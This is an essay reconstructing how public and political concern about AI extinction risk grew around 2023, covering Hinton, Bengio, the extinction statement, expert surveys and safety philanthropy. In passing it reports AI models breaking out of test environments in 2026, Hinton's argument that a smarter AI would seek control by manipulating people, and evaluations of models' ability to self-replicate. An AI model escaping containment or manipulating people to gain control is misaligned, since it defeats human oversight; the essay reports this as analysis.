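Showing that Sydney changed many minds is much harder. None of the polls described above was taken between Roose's article and the pause letter. If the episode had changed how the press wrote about AI in general, more articles should have described AI as having feelings. Ryazanov and colleagues checked this in sentences that described AI in human terms, but their two readers disagreed. One found that sentences attributing emotions or emotionally charged actions to AI rose from 12 in 190 to 21 in 200, while the other found that they fell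 from seven to two. Neither reader found a large change, though a single sensational story could impress readers without affecting how thousands of routine stories were written.

Sydney may have mattered more to writers who already knew the arguments. Bruinsma and colleagues name the columnist Ezra Klein among those who brought fear of extinction into the press, citing his column in The New York Times of 12 March 2023, ten days before the pause letter. Klein had been talking to AI researchers around San Francisco for years. His column relied on a survey, carried out before ChatGPT existed, in which the typical researcher gave a 10 percent chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and die out as a result. The chatbots gave Klein a reason to write about extinction that month, but his material came from people who were already working on the problem, as the groundwork view would predict.

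### GPT-3, a model without a public

GPT-3 is an earlier case of the technology advancing while most people could not try it. OpenAI opened the model to selected programmers in June 2020. That September, the Guardian printed an essay written by GPT-3, with a headline that included the words "Are you scared yet, human?" Specialists were impressed, and some concluded that much stronger systems would come sooner than they had thought.

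Established English-language media reported less on AI after a peak in 2018, according to a study by Nguyen and Hekman cited by Ryazanov and colleagues. Bruinsma and colleagues report that Nguyen also found that articles about AI mentioned its risks less often in 2020 and 2021, the first two years in which people outside OpenAI could use GPT-3.

The pandemic was filling the news in those years, so GPT-3 might have drawn more attention at another time. It was also a weaker model than the one behind ChatGPT and worse at following instructions. The comparison therefore can't show whether the chat window, the free access or the better answers explain the attention ChatGPT drew in 2022. It does count against the simplest form of the technology view, in which people become alarmed once AI reaches a certain level of ability, because the public first had to encounter that ability. The comparison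 is little help in explaining fear of extinction, because GPT-3 never drew the general attention that might have led to it.

### Whether one fear crowds out another

Emily Bender and others feared that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. If they were right, people might have worried more about bias and fraud had chatbots arrived without warnings of extinction.

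In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this with three online experiments on 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Each participant saw either five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or no headlines. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

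In every group of the final and largest experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, and more likely to cause them, than a catastrophe. They thought the two would matter about equally if they happened. Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce worry about anything else. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it.

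Bender's claim was partly about institutions, though, and asking people to read five headlines is a poor test of how a government sets priorities. A government has a limited number of officials and limited parliamentary time, and can devote them to the risk of extinction even if voters care as much about bias as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, accepts the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

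The experiments ran from February to June 2024, after a year of heavy publicity about extinction risk, and people were still more inclined to expect present harms. That seems to have remained true even as alarm about AI has grown much greater. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September 2026 poll, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. If people had encountered chatbots without any famous warnings, they would probably have had the same priorities, with extinction ranked lower.

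### Nobody missed the news

None of the comparisons over time can show what would have happened without ChatGPT, because no population went through the winter of 2022 without hearing about it. If awareness rose between December and April, the cause might have been ChatGPT, the pause letter, the image generators of the previous summer, or a slow trend that had begun years earlier.

Comparing people who had heard of ChatGPT with the 40 percent in Monmouth's poll who had not would not solve the problem, because people who follow technology news differ in many other ways from those who don't. Italy doesn't offer a clean comparison either. Its privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for most of April 2023, but Italians could still read about it, and the ban itself was news. Even the people in Zurich's experiments who saw no headlines had already lived through the events of 2023.

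Week-by-week counts of articles about extinction would help show whether coverage was growing in December and January or only after the letter, but not what would have happened later in 2023 without the letter. The Existential Risk Observatory's most recent rounds hint that more capable systems can eventually make people think of extinction. The author tentatively attributes the rise to 34 percent to faster progress in AI and to what the post calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, along with the media attention it drew. But by then people already knew the warnings and could use them to explain what AI systems did.

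The ideal test would compare a country that had only chatbots with one that had only warnings. Nobody has observed a country with only chatbots, but 2014 and 2015 roughly fit the other case, because famous people warned of catastrophe before the public could try anything like ChatGPT.

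## If Geoffrey Hinton had stayed silent

When Geoffrey Hinton gave his warning, tens of millions of people had already tried a chatbot, and few scientists had done more than he had to make chatbots possible. He began working on neural networks in 1972, as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when hardly anyone believed in them. In 2012 he and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that learned to recognise common objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google for the next decade. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Journalists call him "the godfather of AI".

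### How he changed his mind

For about fifty years Hinton assumed that the human brain would stay ahead of computers for the foreseeable future. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, his doubts began when he tried to save energy by building AI that worked more like a brain, which runs on about 12 watts. He found that the AI got worse as it became more brainlike. Ordinary digital models use far more power, but thousands of copies can run at once and share whatever any of them learns, while people have to teach one another slowly, by talking.

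Hinton was also surprised when a language model explained a joke he had just made up, because he had often told people that AI would not be able to explain why jokes were funny for a long time. Toronto Life identifies the model as ChatGPT, but in another interview that spring Hinton named PaLM, Google's own model, which did not depend on OpenAI releasing anything. Metz, who broke the news of his resignation in The New York Times, dates Hinton's change of mind to 2022, when Google and OpenAI were building much larger systems. So Hinton might well have become alarmed without ChatGPT. He might have felt less urgency, though, because he was also worried about the race between Google and Microsoft that ChatGPT had helped to start.

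Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but by spring 2023 his estimate was five to 20 years. Lazarus (2023) reports in *The godfather of AI* that Hinton had been unable to sleep for months.

When Hinton left Google, he talked about other dangers as well as extinction. He told Metz that his immediate worry was a flood of false photos, videos and text, followed by lost jobs, and that future systems might threaten humanity. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* describes how he explained that last fear at a conference two days after Metz's article appeared. He argued that a system able to set its own intermediate goals will soon learn that more control helps with almost any goal, and that a system much smarter than people could get that control by manipulating them. He said that stopping development might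 be rational but that it was naive to expect it, and that he had no simple solution.

### Who else had spoken

Hinton was 75 and gave his age as one reason for leaving Google, so it is easy to imagine him retiring quietly in May 2023, with the same private beliefs but giving no interviews, signing nothing and meeting no officials. His earlier remarks would remain. In March, while still at Google, he had told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. That remark drew much less attention than his resignation, but it was also much briefer and more guarded than what he said when he resigned, so the difference doesn't prove that the resignation, rather than the message, drew the attention.

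Many other people were also warning about AI. The day after the news broke, the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) called sounding the alarm about AI "a popular pastime" and named Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger among those doing it. But it added that concerned insiders were drawing particular attention.

Some insiders had also spoken before Hinton. Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, signed the pause letter more than five weeks before Hinton's resignation became public. Shortly after that letter, 19 current and former leaders of the main academic society for AI, including Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, published their own letter of warning. Hinton signed neither letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until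 he had left. His warning therefore can't have been necessary for the pause letter or the coverage it received.

Hinton's warning may have affected how seriously people took AI risk afterwards. David Duvenaud, a colleague of Hinton's in Toronto who works on AI safety, told Toronto Life that people had dismissed the signatories of the earlier letters as "a bunch of weird nerds". Jeff Clune, a professor who also advises DeepMind, called Hinton's warning a "thunderclap". He thought it had such an effect because people rarely see someone change sides, least of all the most influential person in the field. Both men work in Hinton's field, so they are better witnesses to the warning's effect on scientists than on the public.

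### Whether Bengio came to it alone

Bengio was changing sides in the same months, a process he described in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of AI and understood the argument, but still thought the danger was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. In the essay, he gives 90 percent odds that human-level AI will arrive in five to 20 years.

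Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other". People can misjudge what influenced them, but the dates support his account. He signed the pause letter in March, when Hinton had said very little in public. Time first reported that Bengio had spoken out in May and later corrected the date to March, so at least one journalist had assumed that he spoke out after Hinton.

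Bengio changed his mind independently of Hinton's warning, but both men were reacting to large language models. Bengio's essay suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 mattered more to him than PaLM did to Hinton, because he worked at a university and encountered these systems when the public did. Delaying ChatGPT by a year could therefore have prevented Bengio's warning more easily than Hinton's. Bengio had also read an explanation of the danger in Russell's book before he felt it. Hinton's influence came later, when Bengio cited a lecture Hinton gave in Cambridge that May on why digital minds would soon surpass human ones.

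Bengio was a very good scientific substitute for Hinton, since the two were the most cited computer scientists in the world, but he made a weaker news story. He had spent his career at a university, so he had no famous employer to leave, and his was one of more than a thousand names on the pause letter in March. Two months later, Kevin Roose described the letter as signed by Musk "and other well-known tech leaders" and did not mention Bengio.

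Hinton's warning meant that two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, he and Bengio, were publicly worried about AI. The third, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the danger was imaginary because AI would have no urge to preserve itself unless somebody built one in. When the Toronto Life reporter asked Hinton whom an ordinary person should believe when the three disagreed, he said, "I would go for the supermajority." If he had stayed silent, there would have been no majority, and a newspaper could have presented the question as a disagreement between two pioneers.

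### The extinction statement

It is harder to say whether the extinction statement would have gone ahead, because Hinton was involved from early on. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the Center for AI Safety first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached several leading AI companies, where some employees signed it. By the day of publication, it had more than 350 signatures.

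Hinton could have contributed to the Center for AI Safety's statement by adding a famous name and by making other people willing to sign. Without his name, the center could still have announced the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the two computer scientists who wrote the standard AI textbook, and two other Turing Award winners, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. Sutskever, by then the chief scientist at OpenAI, also signed. Headlines about industry leaders warning of extinction depended more on the three chief executives than on Hinton.

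None of the three executives needed Hinton's example to raise the issue of AI risk, though they may have signed the statement because he had. All three were already discussing the subject with governments. On 24 May, six days before the statement came out, they talked to Rishi Sunak about risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). In the same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong", and he and two colleagues proposed an international agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

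Hinton's example probably meant more to their employees. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced their fears only in private. Speaking publicly is easier for a junior engineer at Google when the company's most eminent scientist has just done it and the chief executives are doing it too. The date of each signature would show whether people signed faster after 1 May, but Roose gives only the rough order. Without Hinton, the statement would probably still have appeared in the summer of 2023, perhaps some weeks later and with fewer signatories from the companies.

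### Fears that researchers already held

Hendrycks also told Roose that even people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". He had an interest in saying so, because his organisation was trying to show that the fear was respectable. But a survey from before ChatGPT supports him. Between June and August 2022, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) emailed about 4,271 people who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. It asked them to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity.

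The median respondent gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", a 5 percent chance. Forty-eight percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance, while 25 percent gave it none. The median had been the same in 2016, but the share who gave the worst outcome at least a 50 percent chance had risen from 3 to 9 percent, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*.

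Only 17 percent of those contacted replied, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. If nobody who ignored the email shared the worry, the 48 percent would fall to 8 percent at most. The answers were also inconsistent. AI Impacts asked one small group how likely extinction from AI was for any reason, and another how likely it was because people could not control AI. The second is a special case of the first, yet its median, which Ezra Klein used in his column, was twice as high, at 10 percent. Someone who answers 5 percent when asked is also not necessarily afraid. Still, 69 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49 percent in 2016, which suggests that the concern went beyond guessing a number for a survey.

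AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023, after a year of ChatGPT and several months of Hinton's interviews. IFLScience reported that 38 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance, a smaller share than in the previous survey. The second survey covered researchers from more conferences and journals, so the difference may not reflect a real fall, but it gives no evidence that Hinton had frightened his colleagues. Respondents did, however, expect machines to outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than respondents had expected the year before.

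If many researchers were already uneasy in 2022, the main change in 2023 was how freely they talked about it. Duvenaud had worried that specialising in safety would make it harder for his students to get jobs and make him look like a "street-corner guy" predicting the end of the world. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that a year earlier people would have thought you insane for raising the subject. Hinton made it safer to speak, but so did Bengio, Russell and the three chief executives.

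### The officials who called him

Hinton did not expect the attention he received from governments. Toronto Life lists his main contacts:

- Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, took him to dinner for two and a half hours.
- Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, telephoned in early May.
- About a dozen of Sunak's advisers met him at Downing Street.
- In Washington he spoke to the senators Bernie Sanders and Jon Ossoff, the office of Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate, and the White House.

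The meetings were often about subjects other than extinction. Hinton advised Sunak's team to consider a universal basic income because he expected AI to destroy many jobs, and he and Sanders discussed penalties for AI-made disinformation. In July the White House told him in advance that several companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments, so he was not shaping policy on that occasion.

The best evidence of Hinton's influence comes from Canada. Toronto Life reports that the dinner partly informed a code of conduct for companies on managing risks, publishing information about their systems and keeping people in charge of them. But the code was voluntary, and the bill meant to make such rules binding predated ChatGPT and never became law. The magazine also links Vestager's call with new AI safeguards in Europe's data protection law, but it apparently confuses that law with the AI Act,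 which the Commission had proposed two years earlier.

In Britain, others had reached the government before Hinton. Ministers had announced their AI taskforce in April, and the investor Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak later chose to lead it, had published a widely read warning about "God-like AI" that month. The extinction statement seems to have had a clearer influence than Hinton's visit. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, the prime minister said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, almost exactly the statement's wording. If Hinton had stayed silent, Sunak would still have had the statement, the chief executives and his own advisers, and he would probably have held the summit on the same dates.

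### Famous people with nothing to point to

More famous people than Hinton had given the same warning almost a decade earlier. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about how advanced AI could escape human control. That October Elon Musk said that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Newspapers around the world reported these warnings. In a 2015 Monmouth poll, 44 percent of Americans said they were worried.

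Governments did almost nothing in response to the warnings, and none passed a law, created an agency or called a summit on catastrophic AI risk. In October 2016 a White House report on the future of AI concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". Critics inside and outside the industry mocked the warnings. A Washington think tank gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

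Hawking was probably the best-known scientist alive, so fame was not enough to move governments when there was no product to point to. However, Hinton had built the technology, whereas Hawking, Musk and Bostrom had not. An open letter of January 2015 is a closer comparison, because Russell and the founders of DeepMind signed it, and it also led to no government action. But its signatories mostly called for research into making AI beneficial, and did not say that extinction was near.

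The AI products of the 2010s may have made people less afraid. According to Toronto Life, researchers who built AI systems saw how far those systems were from matching a person, and talk of doom became less fashionable. ChatGPT, by contrast, helped Hinton's case in 2023 because it could hold a conversation.

### Experiments with news stories

In its first two surveys of public awareness, the Existential Risk Observatory also tested how people respond to warnings. It showed each group of 50 participants one article or video about extinction from AI, then repeated its questions. In December 2022, an average of 40 percent of each group named AI for the first time or ranked it higher the second time, with results for individual articles and videos ranging from 26 to 64 percent. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3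 percent.

A CNN video featuring Hawking did especially well. One reader suggested this was because people saw Hawking as a genius and did not associate him with either political side. Another pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect. Most of the video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker few viewers would have recognised. The second reader thought Barrat's skill as a speaker might explain the result.

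In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, this time only on Americans. An article in The Economist raised awareness in 52 percent of the participants who read it, and two Fox News items did so in about 30 percent. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in The Economist, compared with roughly 58 percent for Fox, so the Observatory suggested that a trusted outlet helps raise awareness.

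Two articles in Time allow a comparison within one outlet. The article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree, raised readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, the most of any item. The one by Roman Yampolskiy, a professor of computer science, and Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, raised it by about four. If credentials persuaded readers, the second article should have had the larger effect. But Yudkowsky's article was also far more dramatic, since he wrote that everyone on Earth would die.

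These experiments are weak evidence about whether it matters who delivers a warning. With 50 people per item, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. There was also no comparison group, and people who have just read about AI are likely to mention it when asked the same question again, whoever wrote the article. Most importantly, nobody showed participants the same words attributed to different people. The results do suggest that someone without Hinton's standing can move an ordinary reader. His standing may have mattered more to the editors who put him on the front page.

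### A warning from an unknown researcher

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Hajdari (2026) reports in *'A gamble with our lives'* that Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. Few people outside the industry had heard of him, but his posts soon had more than 100 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares his resignation with two earlier ones by more senior people, which drew far fewer views.

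| Person | Position | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Joint head of OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research at Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher at Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

X can count the same person several times, so 100 million views means fewer than 100 million people. Coxon's view count was still at least 16 times Leike's.

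Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Sanders said that the people building AI were admitting it could threaten humanity's future, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the affair with bringing Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together behind a bill to let regulators block dangerous models. That claim rests on one newspaper, and senators seldom agree on a bill in four days, so any talks had probably begun earlier. Sanders had acted before Coxon, unveiling a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September.

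On one reading, this shows that a warning does not need to come from someone eminent once the public is ready for it. Lichtenberg points out that most Americans had turned against new data centres by then, and that AI models had broken out of test environments that summer. He also describes an availability cascade, in which a claim, true or not, seems more plausible the more often people hear it. An arbitrary event can start one, such as the right accounts happening to share an early post. If reach depends so much on timing and luck, somebody other than Hinton could have set off a similar reaction in 2023.

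Alternatively, eminent people may have helped Coxon's warning spread from the start. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Two other safety researchers at the company broadly agreed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* judged that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". Hubinger replied within about a day, while the posts were still spreading, so we can't tell from the view counts how far they would have spread without him.

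Hinton had also been saying much the same for three years, and had won a Nobel Prize in the meantime. Reporters could cite him to show that Coxon was not a crank, and Sanders, one of the first senators to respond, had talked to Hinton about AI in 2023. But Axios attributed the panic to millions of people discovering that AI researchers seriously discuss extinction. If that was news to them in 2026, they had either missed Hinton's warning or forgotten it, which fits the small rise in public awareness in the year after he gave it.

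Blake Lemoine, like Coxon, was a little-known employee who made an alarming claim, but experts ridiculed Lemoine, whereas senior colleagues backed Coxon. Lemoine's claim was also very different and much harder to believe, so expert support is not the only possible explanation for the different outcomes. If expert support was important, an unknown researcher who resigned with a warning in May 2023 would have needed someone eminent to agree. Bengio and Russell, who had already signed the pause letter, would probably have agreed, while LeCun would have told reporters that there was nothing to fear.

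## If there had been no earlier safety funding

Hinton and Bengio became worried without being paid to. But nonprofits funded by donations organised both open letters of 2023, and governments got much of their expertise that year from people whose work philanthropists had supported. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023), a hostile opinion piece, argued that the subcultures behind the fear would have "languished in obscurity" without so much money from Silicon Valley billionaires.

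Removing the earlier safety funding can mean two scenarios. In the narrow one, donors give nothing to AI safety, but the AI companies develop as they did. In the broader one, the movement that worried about AI never exists, and some of the companies may not exist either, because members of the movement helped start them.

### What the money bought

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of AI safety. Most of the money it directs comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

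Some of the early money went to universities. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to help Stuart Russell launch a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 for another five years.

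The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, received much more. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 to launch the centre. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* announced that it would provide nonpartisan analysis of what new technologies mean for national security, a much broader subject than extinction. Open Philanthropy later added $8 million. CSET also received money from outside the safety movement. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $2 million in November 2019 for the centre's programme on AI and cybersecurity.

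Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in policy. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the cost of the first year's programme, on AI and biosecurity, at $2,869,940. That is about $190,000 for each of the 15 fellows Open Philanthropy names, including training and grants to some of their hosts. Five worked in government, including one in Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one for the Defense Department. The other ten went to think tanks and similar organisations.

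A smaller grant of $1.25 million over two years went to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI act in people's interests. Open Philanthropy had already supported the center in March 2022. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release to see whether the models could copy themselves and keep running without human help.

Together with what Open Philanthropy gave the organisers of the two open letters before 2023, these grants come to about $92 million. The recipients had not spent all of it by 2023. More than two thirds went to CSET, and about 8 percent went to the organisers of the letters.

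### Who paid for the two letters

The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, owed little to Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records a grant of $1,186,000 in August 2015, alongside a $10 million programme that Elon Musk funded. In its review of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) described it as a contribution to research projects that the institute had selected after a public call for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists five more grants totalling $726,000, the last in 2020.

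By 2023 the institute did not need such sums, because Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given it about $665 million in another cryptocurrency in 2021. But the pause letter probably did not need a rich organiser, since a web page and a few weeks of emails cost very little. The institute had published its first open letter in January 2015, when volunteers ran it and Musk had not yet announced his $10 million. One co-founder, Jaan Tallinn, was already wealthy from his work as an engineer at Skype, but it probably helped the volunteers most that famous scientists answered their messages.

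Some campaigners complain that the movement's funders were reluctant to support a pause. According to a commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion on the movement's forum, the campaigner Holly Elmore believed that many institutions would not pay for public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence.

The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, depended much more on safety donors. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, so its success cannot have prompted the grant. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November, had given the center $6.5 million earlier in the year. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records another $4,025,729 in April 2023, the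 month before the statement. But by then donors had new reasons to give, and some of the April money might have come even without earlier safety funding.

Both of Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support, so the center could spend them as it liked. Nobody seems to have paid for the statement in particular. David Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, came up with the idea of a one-sentence statement and could have proposed it without the center. The center's staff contacted hundreds of professors and executives, checked their signatures and dealt with reporters on the day.

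### Advisers in London and Washington

The British government's interest had sources other than the safety nonprofits' letters. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) dates Rishi Sunak's AI taskforce to April 2023, before the extinction statement. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as being in a panic by June, when Sunak announced the summit, and mentions both the statement and the new chatbots. Demis Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Hassabis ran an AI company, so his access to Sunak did not depend on philanthropic grants.

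Safety funding mattered more once the government needed staff. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report (2023), when Ian Hogarth arrived to lead it in June, the surrounding department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a PhD to join in April. By September the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of such experience between them. Their previous workplaces included DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Russell's centre at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had funded the last three.

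The taskforce's advisers included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had co-founded the Alignment Research Center. Its partners included ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and RAND, a large research institute that works mostly on defence. It also hired a cybersecurity company, and its board included a senior doctor and the head of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency. The progress report was partly an advertisement for recruits, so it made the team sound impressive, but its list of names is easy to check. That list is the best evidence that grants made years earlier affected what a government could do in 2023. Without those organisations, Hogarth would have had to recruit mainly from companies that could pay far more than the civil service.

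In the United States, the argument was about influence. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised a Politico report from that October, which found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI, and his three main allies on the subject each had a fellow in their office. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, but critics told Politico that the fellows had a conflict of interest. They also feared that a focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from rules that would constrain AI companies sooner.

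Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the fellowship and then spun it off as a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Zwetsloot said Horizon took no positions on policy and turned down donors who wanted to use the fellowship to get particular policies. Fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Some fellows' work was unrelated to extinction, and one had helped to run the government's free Covid test programme. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later counted nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. It also quoted a source close to the institute who knew fellows sceptical of the movement's ideas.

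These replies answer the charge that donors gave the fellows orders. They are less persuasive about selection, because a fellowship in AI policy will attract people who already think AI is important, whoever pays for it. The fellows may have influenced senators' understanding of AI, but Congress passed no major AI law in 2023 that could have depended on them.

CSET may have had more influence on President Biden's executive order. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, later became head of RAND. In October 2023 he told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner, though he had reason to be generous about his own staff's work. A more direct link is Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity and was the White House's special adviser on AI when it wrote the order.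 But Hewlett had helped to pay for that programme, and as an expert in cybersecurity, Buchanan might well have joined the White House without having worked at CSET.

### If only the grants had vanished

For the narrow version, the smallest sensible change is that donors fund no work on catastrophic AI risk from January 2015 onwards. By then Bostrom had published his book, and Musk and Hawking had given their warnings, so the ideas were already circulating.

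Removing earlier safety funding from the scenario is complicated because some of the donors also invested in AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were among Anthropic's first investors. The scenario has to keep their investments, treating them as ordinary business, or it would remove Anthropic too. It does have to remove Open Philanthropy's 2017 commitment of $30 million to OpenAI, which was a grant. OpenAI could probably have replaced that money, since Microsoft invested $1 billion two years later.

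The table gives a best guess for each event. All of the entries are inferences.

| Event in 2023 | Who could have organised it without grants | Likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Max Tegmark and other volunteers, or an academic society | Fewer signatures, or milder demands |
| Hinton's warning | Hinton | None |
| Extinction statement | Krueger, Russell or the AI companies | Later, and perhaps never in one agreed sentence |
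| British taskforce and summit | Sunak and his advisers | Similar dates, with more advice from companies and security officials |
| American executive order | The White House | Less about the most powerful models |
| AI fellows in Congress | Probably nobody on the same scale | Little by the end of the year |

The scientists would still have been worried. Hinton worked at Google, and his doubts came from his own research and from PaLM. Russell was a tenured professor who warned about AI in a 2014 newspaper article with Hawking, two years before his centre's first grant. Bengio's case is less clear. He was a well-funded professor, and GPT-4 alarmed him, but he had already learned the argument from Russell's book. Russell would probably have written the book anyway, perhaps a little later. Open Philanthropy had also given Bengio's institute in Montreal $2.4 million for safety research in 2017.

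Journalists would have reported what such people said. *The New York Times* would have covered Hinton's resignation without a nonprofit's prompting, and Kevin Roose needed no grant to spend an evening talking to Sydney. But Ezra Klein's column relied on a survey by AI Impacts, which depended on donations. Without that survey, Klein could still have quoted worried researchers, but he could not have said how many there were, and a critic could much more easily have dismissed them as a few eccentrics.

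Without earlier safety funding, the public would probably have heard about AI risk through a series of personal warnings. Hinton spoke of several dangers at once, and reporters would have kept treating extinction as one item in a list. The extinction statement singled it out and gave Sunak a sentence to repeat. An academic society might have issued a statement, as the leaders of the main one for AI did in the spring of 2023. Their letter was much more cautious than either of the nonprofits' letters and is now largely forgotten.

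Governments would have been short of independent experts. The Frontier AI Taskforce said that without neutral testers, companies would be "marking their own homework". Without ARC Evals or Redwood Research, a minister who wanted to know whether a model was dangerous would have asked the company that made it, or the intelligence services. The industry might therefore have had more power without safety donors, which is a problem for critics who think the donors gave it too much.

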